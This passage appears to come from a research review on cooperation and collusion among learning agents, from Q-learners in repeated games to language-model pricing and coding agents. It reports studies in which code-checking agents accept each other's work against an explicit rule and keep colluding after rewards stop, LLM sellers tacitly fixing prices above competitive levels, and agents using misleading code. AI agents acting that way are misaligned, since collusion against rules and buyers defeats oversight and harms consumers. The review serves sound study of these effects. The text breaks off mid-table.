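The two gaps are equal at the critical discount factor

$$\gamma^c=\frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)-\varepsilon(R+T-P-S)\right]}.$$

Above this threshold, the learners should spend more time on WSLS than on always defect. The thresholds for the example payoffs are as follows.

| Exploration rate | WSLS is an equilibrium if $\gamma$ exceeds | WSLS is harder to leave than always defect if $\gamma$ exceeds |
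|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Between the two thresholds, a pair of WSLS players can keep cooperating for some time, but in the long run the learners should mostly defect. More exploration raises both thresholds because it makes a WSLS partner's response to a defection less reliable.

When exploration is rare, the critical value of the discount factor is $(T+P-R-S)/(R-P)$. In the donation game this is $2c/(b-c)$, so even very patient learners need a benefit of more than three times the cost. WSLS is risk-dominant against always defect under the same condition. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used in the path from always defect to WSLS, the critical value is 1, so no discount factor below 1 can exceed it. Learners in that game can reach WSLS from optimistic estimates and stay there for a while, but Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts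 that they will spend most of their time defecting if exploration never stops.

### How well the barrier predicts cooperation

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They simulated each combination from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. They scored the rule's predictions using macro F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperative strategies would take up most of the time.

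The rule was better at predicting where defection stops dominating than where full cooperation begins. It scored about 0.95 for whether both players defected in more than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both cooperated in at least half. Part of the difference comes from exploration, because two WSLS players that explore at a rate of 0.2 both cooperate in only 67% of rounds, even if neither changes its strategy. Near and above the critical value, the learners also spent a fair amount of time with one cooperating and the other defecting, and they took each role about equally often.

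The main tests used learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1, because at lower rates the starting point often still affected the results after 200 million rounds. When both rates were 0.025, the score fell to 0.82. A seller that changed its price once a minute would need about 380 years to complete 200 million rounds. For slower learners, the initial estimates may matter more than the long-run shares.

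### Fluctuations from learning itself

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied the effects of exploration and of limited experience separately in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where learners remember only the previous round. They found that cooperation was more common when learners valued the future highly, explored little and had a small learning rate. Random fluctuations in the learning process had the largest effect, doubling the final rate of cooperation to as much as 80%.

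Fluctuations can push learners out of cooperation as well as defection, so they help cooperation only if defection is easier to leave. This may explain why Geng and colleagues' learners moved from always defect to WSLS in a donation game where the benefit was five times the cost. The learners' discount factor was 0.999, far above the critical value of about 0.5 for rare exploration. By the same reasoning, fluctuations should do little for cooperation where the benefit is less than three times the cost.

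In other simulations, too, cooperation depends on patience and stable estimates. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two Q-learners act much like WSLS players when they have a strong memory and give future rewards a lot of weight. Otherwise, they become tolerant of each other's defections, and cooperation breaks down. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) found that Q-learners cooperate under narrower conditions than stochastic stability implies.

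Geng and colleagues also let agents learn which of 100 strategies to use. Each strategy sets the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and after the partner defects. The population moved from always defect through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle, so a population can keep changing its strategies without changing its payoffs much.

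### Why the results differ

Whether Q-learners cooperate depends on what they remember, where they start and whether they ever stop exploring. The table applies the conditions above to two donation games. In the two rows on WSLS, exploration is assumed to be rare.

| Condition | Benefit is 2.5 times the cost | Benefit is 5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learners without memory can keep returning to cooperation | Exploration rate below 0.37 | Exploration rate below 0.55 |
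| WSLS is an equilibrium | $\gamma$ above 0.67 | $\gamma$ above 0.25 |
| WSLS is harder to leave than always defect | Never | $\gamma$ above 0.5 |

In the first game, learners with a discount factor of 0.9 could cooperate in cycles if they had no memory. With one round of memory, they could learn win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) if they started with optimistic estimates, but under constant exploration they would probably defect most of the time. A short simulation might show cooperation in all three cases. In the second game, WSLS also has the higher barrier, so cooperation should survive a much longer test.

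### Exploration when defection damages the environment

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, more exploration makes win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) harder to sustain. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that when the players' actions change their environment, a moderate amount of exploration can eliminate the defecting outcome.

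The two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. Any defection degrades the environment, and both players then get nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each round. The players see only the state of the environment and don't remember each other's actions. They use actor–critic learning, in which one part of the program estimates the value of each action and another gradually makes the better actions more likely. An exploration parameter $\eta$ pulls the probabilities of the actions back towards an even split. At equilibrium, the players choose by the softmax rule with $\eta$ as the temperature.

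With a discount factor of 0.9, their equations give these stable outcomes:

| Exploration $\eta$ | Chance that a player cooperates while the environment is healthy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

The defecting outcome disappears when $\eta$ reaches about 0.9, and cooperation is the only stable outcome until $\eta$ reaches about 1.95. High cooperation also disappears when $\eta$ is above about 4.7. When each player has a 51% chance of cooperating, both cooperate in only about a quarter of healthy rounds, and the environment is healthy only about 6% of the time.

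Moderate exploration helps here because it draws habitual defectors towards cooperating half the time. When the two players are equally likely to cooperate, cooperation is the better action once that probability exceeds 48%. After defectors pass this point, the value of a healthy environment leads them the rest of the way to cooperation. In the original stag hunt, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than 75% of the time, so a pull towards an even split favours hare.

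## Whether price collusion between algorithms survives noise

When the players are sellers, cooperation means high prices, so buyers gain from anything that breaks it up. Much of the current research on this began in 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Lee's market, described in the first section, is a four-seller version. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Each program remembered the last round's prices and explored less over time. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. According to Lee, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

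Other economists doubted that punishment kept prices high. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that prices can look collusive simply because the programs explored too little. Under noise, prices held up by punishment should recover after an occasional cut, while prices that are high because the programs stopped looking for better ones should fall if exploration continues.

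### Sellers without memory

*On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies Q-learners that cannot punish each other because they have no memory. In its simulations, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to 1. Each seller picks one of ten prices from 0.1 to 1. The cheaper seller gets all the sales, and sellers with equal prices split them. The only strict equilibrium is for both to charge 0.1.

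In round $t$ of the main simulations, each seller explores with probability $e^{-0.0001t}$. On average, a seller makes about 10,000 exploratory moves in total, but fewer than one after round 100,000. Prices count as settled once neither seller's best-rated price has changed for 100,000 rounds. Sellers can pass that test because they have stopped trying other prices.

The average final price was at least 0.69 for every learning rate up to 0.8 when the discount factor was 0.95, but never exceeded 0.20 when it was zero. A higher discount factor can't raise prices by supporting punishment here, so it must raise them in some other way. Xu and Zhao trace the effect to the Q-learning update, which adds the discounted value of the best-rated price to the profit from each round. While the sellers are still choosing mostly at random, this pushes their estimated values for all prices up to about 6.5.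 If both sellers charged 0.1 forever, each would earn a discounted total of only 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1.

The inflated estimates interrupt price wars. A seller that wins the whole market at a price of 0.3 comes to value that price at 0.3/0.05 = 6, which is less than 6.5, so it gives up the price even though it is winning. Its rival, which sells nothing, also tries another price. If both happen to choose 0.7, they share the market, come to value that price at 0.35/0.05 = 7, and stay there. A price floor can therefore lower prices, by making the lowest price worth more than 6.5 to a seller that wins the market. When Xu and Zhao raised the minimum price above about 0.33, the sellers almost always ended up at the minimum.

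Their theorem applies when sellers keep exploring at a small constant rate. Any common price can last forever without exploration if both sellers rate it highest, but only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable when they explore. Suppose both sellers charge 0.8, which they value at 8, and one of them values 0.7 at 7.95. If that seller tries 0.7 once, it wins the whole market, and the trial is worth 0.7 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.3. At a learning rate of 0.15, its estimate for 0.7 rises just above 8, and it switches. Its rival now sells nothing and must eventually change its price too.

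Xu and Zhao proved that a single exploratory move can bring the sellers closer to the competitive state from any other stable state. The price sometimes jumps up along the way, but each step lowers an inflated estimate or makes the next price cut more likely. Leaving the competitive state takes at least two exploratory moves, because a seller there already expects to sell nothing if it alone raises its price, so trying it once changes nothing. In terms of Young's trees, each arrow towards the competitive state requires one mistake, and a tree rooted at any other state requires at least one more mistake in total than the tree rooted at the competitive state.

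The theorem applies to two sellers in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and some auctions. It does not cover the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the higher-priced seller still makes some sales. It also describes a limit that real sellers may never approach. In simulations with constant exploration, collusion almost disappeared when the discount factor was below about 0.75. Above 0.8, the average price stayed more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level, even though each seller made at least 10,000 exploratory moves on average.

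### Sellers that remember and test their beliefs

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* reaches the opposite conclusion for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms each produce a whole number of units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If each makes 3, the price rises from 4 to 6 and each earns 18. A firm that makes 4 or 5 units while the other makes 3 earns 20.

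The firms see a public signal of each other's output, which may contain errors, and remember the last several signals, so they can punish cheating. Suppose both produce 3 units unless one of the last two signals indicated cheating, in which case both produce 4. A firm that cheats gains 2 in profit that round and loses 2 in each of the next two. With accurate signals, this deters cheating if the discount factor exceeds 0.62.

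Competing in every round is still an equilibrium, so the result depends on how the firms learn. They use the belief-testing rule from the section on kinds of noise. Under this rule, firms explore less when they expect higher profits, so the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm. If the chance of exploring is 0.01 raised to a quarter of the firm's profit per round, it is one in 100 million when the firms compete and one in a billion when they collude. The ratio between these two chances grows without limit as exploration becomes rarer, so in the long run the firms spend nearly all their time colluding.

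The general theorem requires firms to remember enough signals, value the future enough and observe output accurately enough. Under these conditions, some learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, meaning that the worst-off firm earns more than the least profitable firm would under competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. A longer memory never reduces the worst-off firm's expected profit.

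This collusion is inevitable, as the paper describes it, only in the long run and with suitably chosen parameters. In the example, two firms that start by competing would need tens of millions of tests before either explored, and each test follows many rounds of play. The firms must also know how output affects profits, run their tests on a common schedule and restart the market together to collect data on its opening rounds. Independent sellers could hardly do that without an agreement. Remembering past play is also demanding, since two firms with ten possible output levels each can produce a million different histories in three rounds.

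### Why the two theorems disagree

| | Xu and Zhao | Cournot theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What sellers remember | Nothing about past rounds | Recent public signals |
| How often they explore | Equally often in every state | Less often when profits are high |
| What one exploratory move changes | One seller's estimate for one price | One firm's beliefs and whole strategy, after which every firm's beliefs can fail their tests |
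| What they know about the market | Only the profits they have received | How everyone's actions affect their profits |

Collusion can be an equilibrium only if the sellers have memory. A high price can then be a best reply, so a seller with accurate estimates has no reason to change it. Without memory, high prices last only until exploration corrects the sellers' estimates, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

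The exploration rule affects which outcome lasts. Xu and Zhao excluded softmax exploration because it makes sellers less likely to move away from a highly rated price, which favours collusion even without memory. Memory can also sustain collusion without this bias. In Meylahn and Schäfer's prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners with one round of memory explored at a constant rate and still mostly cooperated in many games if they were patient enough.

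Neither theorem settles the dispute about Calvano and colleagues' programs, which have memory but stop exploring. Even if the programs sustain collusion through real punishment, the collusion could last so long because they have stopped exploring.

### Demand shocks and trading algorithms

Punishment works only if sellers can tell when someone has cheated. A drop in sales may mean that a rival has cut its price or that demand is weak. In the Cournot example, suppose 5% of signals are wrong, whether or not anyone cheated. With two rounds of punishment, the firms still collude in 0.95² = 90% of rounds, and a discount factor of 0.68 is enough to deter cheating. If 30% of signals are wrong, two rounds of punishment no longer deter cheating, however patient the firms are. Four rounds would deter almost perfectly patient firms, but because of false alarms they would then collude in only 24% of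 rounds.

Moderate shocks have not ended collusion in simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the collusion Calvano and colleagues found persisted when demand was random. Fish and colleagues found the same for sellers built on language models. According to Lee's review, Calvano and colleagues also found collusion in 2021 among Q-learners that could not monitor one another perfectly.

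Noise can even create high profits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulates Q-learning traders who know what an asset is really worth. If they compete, they trade aggressively on that knowledge and the market price soon reflects it, so they would all profit more, at other investors' expense, by trading less. Each trader sees past prices but not the others' orders, which are mixed with random orders from uninformed traders.

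When there were few random orders and prices did not closely follow the asset's value, the programs learned a punishment strategy in which a large price movement triggered a period of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits. When random orders were more variable or prices more efficient, the programs could not learn this strategy, as the theory predicts, but they still traded too little and earned more than they would have under competition.

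Dou and colleagues attribute this to biased learning. Suppose aggressive trading is really worth 10 and cautious trading 9. If an unlucky trade lowers a program's estimate for aggressive trading to 8, the program stops trading aggressively and rarely corrects the estimate. If a lucky trade raises the estimate to 12, the program keeps trading aggressively and soon learns that the true value is 10. The effect of bad luck therefore lasts longer, and the programs become too cautious. Trying the rejected strategy more often could correct this mistake, but it would not by itself end collusion that depends on punishment.

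Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. So noise that prevents punishment may not help other investors much if it also stops the programs from learning to compete.

### Differences between language-model sellers

Sellers built on language models add another disturbance, because rivals may use different models, instructions or data. Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of such differences with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the two-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' market. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Sellers normally saw their own results and their rival's prices for up to 100 past rounds, but were not told how demand worked. Each setting had ten runs, which ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

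| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | About 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One uses a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion. A difference in model size only delayed it. The larger model held its price steady, and the smaller one learned to follow.

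The theory behind the experiment explains the direction of these effects better than their size. A seller with a discount factor of zero should ignore future punishment and always choose its best price for the current round. In a typical run, such a seller charged about $1.60 against a rival charging $1.65, although its best reply was about $1.55. By the market's demand formula, that mistake lowered its profit by only about 1%. A seller has little reason to correct such a small mistake, which helps keep prices above the competitive level.

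In all 20 runs, pairing a patient language model with a trained Q-learner prevented prices from settling. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% when it kept learning.

More sellers also made collusion harder, but less than the reported figures suggest. Three sellers charged $2.00 on average, exactly the monopoly price. Four charged $1.63, and the lowest price among five averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, which makes the prices with four and five sellers look nearly competitive. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The four sellers therefore charged 23% above the competitive price for their market, and even the lowest price among five was 15% above it.

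A check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per setting, casts more doubt on the idea that differences between sellers protect buyers. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, compared with $2.00 when one was patient and the other impatient, and $2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. All three prices are above the monopoly level, so the lower price under unequal patience brought the sellers closer to their maximum joint profit. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 0.33 per round in that pair, compared with 0.24 in the patient pair.

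Telling the sellers in the prompt to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. It cut the average price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to $1.04, barely above cost. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check for it.

### Markets with models from several companies

Lee tested four inexpensive models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in markets with four sellers, using every equal mixture of two or all four models. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 200 periods. Profit is scaled from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, and the outcome for buyers from 0 under monopoly to 1 under competition. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

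| Sellers | Profit | Buyers' benefit | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
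| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, but the outcome depended on which models were present. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped lowering its price early, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. Only the mixed market with one of each model was significantly less profitable than the single-model markets for the same models. In markets with four GPT sellers, prices never settled, but in 14 of 20 runs they drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly level.

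Punishment seems to have played little part once prices had settled. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek each cut their price more than half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini did so 22% of the time, Claude 18% and DeepSeek 31%. Claude changed its price in only 3% of the later periods. Prices seem to have stayed high more because the sellers stopped experimenting than because a threat deterred price cuts. A rival that kept testing lower prices could probably have taken advantage of the high prices.

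DeepSeek did so on a small scale. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. On the table's profit scale, the Gemini sellers earned 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. If the firms using Gemini copied their more successful rivals, all four would be using DeepSeek, and their profit would fall to 0.24. If they foresaw this drop, they would keep Gemini. So whether this collusion would survive a change of model depends on how firms choose their models, and copying the top earner would help buyers.

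### Replacing a partner after collusion has formed

The experiments with language-model sellers above used the same models throughout. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) changed the conditions after collusion had formed, but its agents checked code instead of selling. Two agents each tested a Python function and then accepted or rejected the other's result. A rule allowed them to accept only after seeing the other's complete log, which never fitted through their message channel, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept despite the rule.

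Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second joint acceptance, 15 histories for each of three models, and then resumed them under different conditions. After the agents received a notice that rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of later episodes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100%. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every case. When GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

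The effect of replacing one agent with a newcomer that had no memory depended on the reward. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted, so no pair colluded, although the remaining agent still accepted most of the time. With the reward, collusion usually returned. It re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. Collusion always formed between DeepSeek agents, even when both were new. When the newcomer came from another company, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

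In evolutionary terms, the newcomer is a mutant that the remaining agent converts, but only while the reward makes conversion worthwhile. Sellers have a similar continuing incentive, because high prices are profitable as long as rivals match them. But a seller can gain by undercutting, while the agents in this task gained nothing from rejecting correct work. Replacing a seller might therefore disrupt a cartel more easily.

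Cahyono ran a small pricing pilot with GPT-6-Luna to test whether collusion survives when a new agent replaces one firm. Collusion emerged in three of five markets. In those three, both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 later periods when the same firms continued, but in only 9 of 30 after a replacement. The new agents started well above the monopoly price, so replacement pushed prices above the collusive range. Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test.

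The evidence is clearer for Q-learners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in 2022 that collusion between trained pricing programs was fragile when they faced a new rival, because each had learned to play against one partner. This fits Keppo and colleagues' experiment, in which trained Q-learners failed to settle with language models.

### Evidence from real markets

Real sellers face changing demand and rivals, and their software does not always work as intended. Lee's review describes three studies suggesting that algorithms can keep prices high despite this. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose in local two-firm markets after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for every seller when only some adopt faster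 pricing technology.

The petrol study is consistent with the experiments in which dissimilar sellers found it harder to collude. In the work on faster pricing, by contrast, a difference between sellers raises prices. None of the three shows which learning rule or punishment strategy kept prices up, or how the sellers would respond if a regulator forced one of them to explore. Keppo and colleagues add that sellers haven't used language models long enough to produce large-scale public data.

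## Language-model strategies under selection and noise

The pricing agents in the previous section chose each price as they went along. A language model can also write a complete strategy in advance for a program to follow. Matches between programs take almost no computing power to simulate, so researchers can study populations in which agents copy whichever strategies earn the most.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The self-critique prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the prose prompt first presented the dilemma as a story, such as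 a trade negotiation.

The strategies then competed in populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Every agent played every other for 1,000 rounds, drawing a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude before each match. The population evolved by a Moran process, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. In the noisy version, each action had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite.

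Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs from the balanced start and 67% from the aggressive one. From the balanced start, they took over in 4% to 19% of runs without errors and 15% to 37% of runs with errors, depending on the model and prompt. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved much alike, mostly resembling tit-for-tat, so a neutral takeover was also a cooperative outcome.

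### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each condition 500 times instead of 100. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models wrote their strategies from the default prompt.

| Model | Balanced start, no errors | Balanced start, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
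| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected if attitude had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Errors helped aggressive agents for every model, prompt and starting population. But in 18 of the 24 noisy conditions, these agents still took over no more often than their starting share would predict. So errors mostly removed a disadvantage and rarely created an advantage. The six exceptions were all Gemini strategies written from the prose or self-critique prompt. (The paper's text counts two cases above 67%, but its table has a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70%.)

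Self-critique made aggression more successful even without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.89 per round against its cooperative ones with the default prompt and 2.82 with self-critique, mainly because they cooperated more. With self-critique, they took over in 59% of error-free runs that started with an aggressive majority, compared with 12% with the default prompt. Adding errors raised the self-critique rate only to 62%.

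The 500 runs reduce the effect of luck in who gets copied, but they all draw on one small set of strategies per model and prompt. A second set might give different results. The noisy games used strategies written with errors in mind, so comparing them with the noise-free games mixes the effect of errors with the effect of different strategies. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, which makes it hard to separate a model's attitude from its coding.

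All three companies have released stronger models since. The newest models in the studies below, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, are not their developers' strongest, and none of those studies repeats this test.

### Why errors help aggressive agents

Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can hide aggression. Without noise, a defection after a run of cooperation must be deliberate, but with noise it may be an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate. However, their payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default strategies suggest a different cause.

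| Average payoff per round | No errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative against cooperative | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.56 | 1.51 |

Aggressive strategies gained almost nothing from errors. The cooperative ones lost nearly a third of what they had earned from each other.

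We can check that this loss explains the result by putting the payoffs into the formula for the Moran process. If we treat cooperative and neutral agents as one type, the formula predicts that aggressive agents will take over from a balanced start in 5% of runs without errors and 14% of runs with errors. The simulations gave 4% and 15%. The prediction rises from 5% to about 15% if errors change only what the non-aggressive agents earn from each other, but stays at about 5% if errors change only the payoffs in matches with an aggressive agent.

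Most of the loss was avoidable. At this error rate, two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 per round, two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players 2.60, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies did worse than any of these because they responded to errors with long stretches of mutual defection. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62.

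Hidden aggression may matter more with the prose prompt. With that prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.29 against cooperative ones without errors and 2.53 with errors, while errors lowered the cooperative strategies' payoffs against each other by only 0.08.

This also suggests why errors usually moved the results toward the starting shares but not much further. In a Moran process, smaller payoff differences leave more to chance, so when errors reduce the rewards of cooperation, the outcome depends more on how many agents of each kind there were at the start.

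### Live play with a recurring random player

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose every move during play. Their tournaments started with two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average payoffs gained copies and the others lost them. In one tournament, they also brought back a randomly moving player whenever selection would have removed it, which they call mutation.

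In that tournament, generous tit-for-tat grew from two copies to four, as did a program that guesses its partner's strategy and plays the best reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from two to three, and GPT-4o mini stayed at two. In the tournament without the returning random player, generous tit-for-tat stayed at two and the guessing program reached seven. A random player defects half the time for no reason, so forgiveness may have helped. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be luck.

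The returning player hardly changed how the models played. Gemini cooperated in 84% of its moves when that player was included and 85% when it wasn't, and GPT-4o mini in 87% and 88%. Match length had a much larger effect. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and grew to 16 of the 24 agents, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had disappeared by the third phase.

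A random player is also a narrow kind of mutation. It tests whether strategies can cope with one recurring disruptive opponent, but it cannot gradually spread through a population or make it easier for another mutant to invade, as unconditional cooperators can for defectors.

### Agents that read each other's code

A program can read its opponent's program before choosing a move, which could make aggression easier to detect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Its agents wrote programs for ten-round games, saw their opponent's previous program and the results, and then rewrote their own, ten times in all.

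Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried misleading code and attacks on weaknesses in their opponents' programs, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. They also relied less on reading the other program during play and more on what had happened in earlier games.

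Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the second game, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes their coin. In this game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every mixed starting population.

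Readable code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperation would win, even in the game where cooperation was stable. In designs like Chassang's, agents that refuse to trade with anyone whose written rules are selfish need to recognise misleading rules as well as openly selfish ones. The replicator equation leaves out continuing mutation, so it cannot show whether the cooperative or the deceptive population would last longer under noise. The payoffs came from ten runs per pairing with a single model.

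### Higher stakes and stronger selection

Selection can work against cooperation when more is at stake, even if the game is otherwise the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change any best reply or equilibrium, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave the same at every scale.

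The size of the payoffs does matter in the study's evolutionary baseline, which uses the rare-mutation limit. In this baseline, 100 imagined players choose among always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and WSLS, and copy one another more readily when the payoff difference is larger. Multiplying the payoffs by ten therefore has the same effect as making the players ten times as sensitive to them. All four strategies coexist at the smallest stakes, where copying is nearly random, while almost everyone defects at the largest stakes.

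The five language models moved in the opposite direction on average. At factors of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of their games looked most like always defect, compared with 45% to 100% in the baseline. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 account for most of the shift. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the payoff scales, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

No selection acted on the models, so this isn't evidence that they would resist it. The baseline suggests that if operators copied successful agents more eagerly when the stakes were high, the models that cooperate most at high stakes could be the first to lose users. However, the baseline includes only four simple strategies, and most of the models' games didn't exactly match any of them.

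### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to groups of up to 256. Six models each wrote 512 strategies from a prompt asking for a collective approach and 512 from one asking for an exploitative approach. The strategies played three games for 20 rounds each:

- In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among everyone.
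- In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players share a stock, such as a fishery, that shrinks if they take too much.

Newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users asked for exploitative strategies. In the public goods game, groups of exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 agents never cooperated and earned the lowest possible payoff, though DeepSeek R1's exploitative agents did well. In the common resource game, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did almost as badly as possible unless most agents had collective prompts, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better.

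Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who switch to successful combinations of model and attitude. Users play in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, the 64 users with the highest payoffs keep their strategies and the rest copy others in proportion to payoff. Each copied combination then has a 10% chance of mutating. A simulation stops when one combination reaches 75% of the population, or after 200 generations.

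| Game | Groups of 4: most common attitude at the end | Groups of 4: group payoff | Groups of 64: most common attitude at the end | Groups of 64: group payoff |
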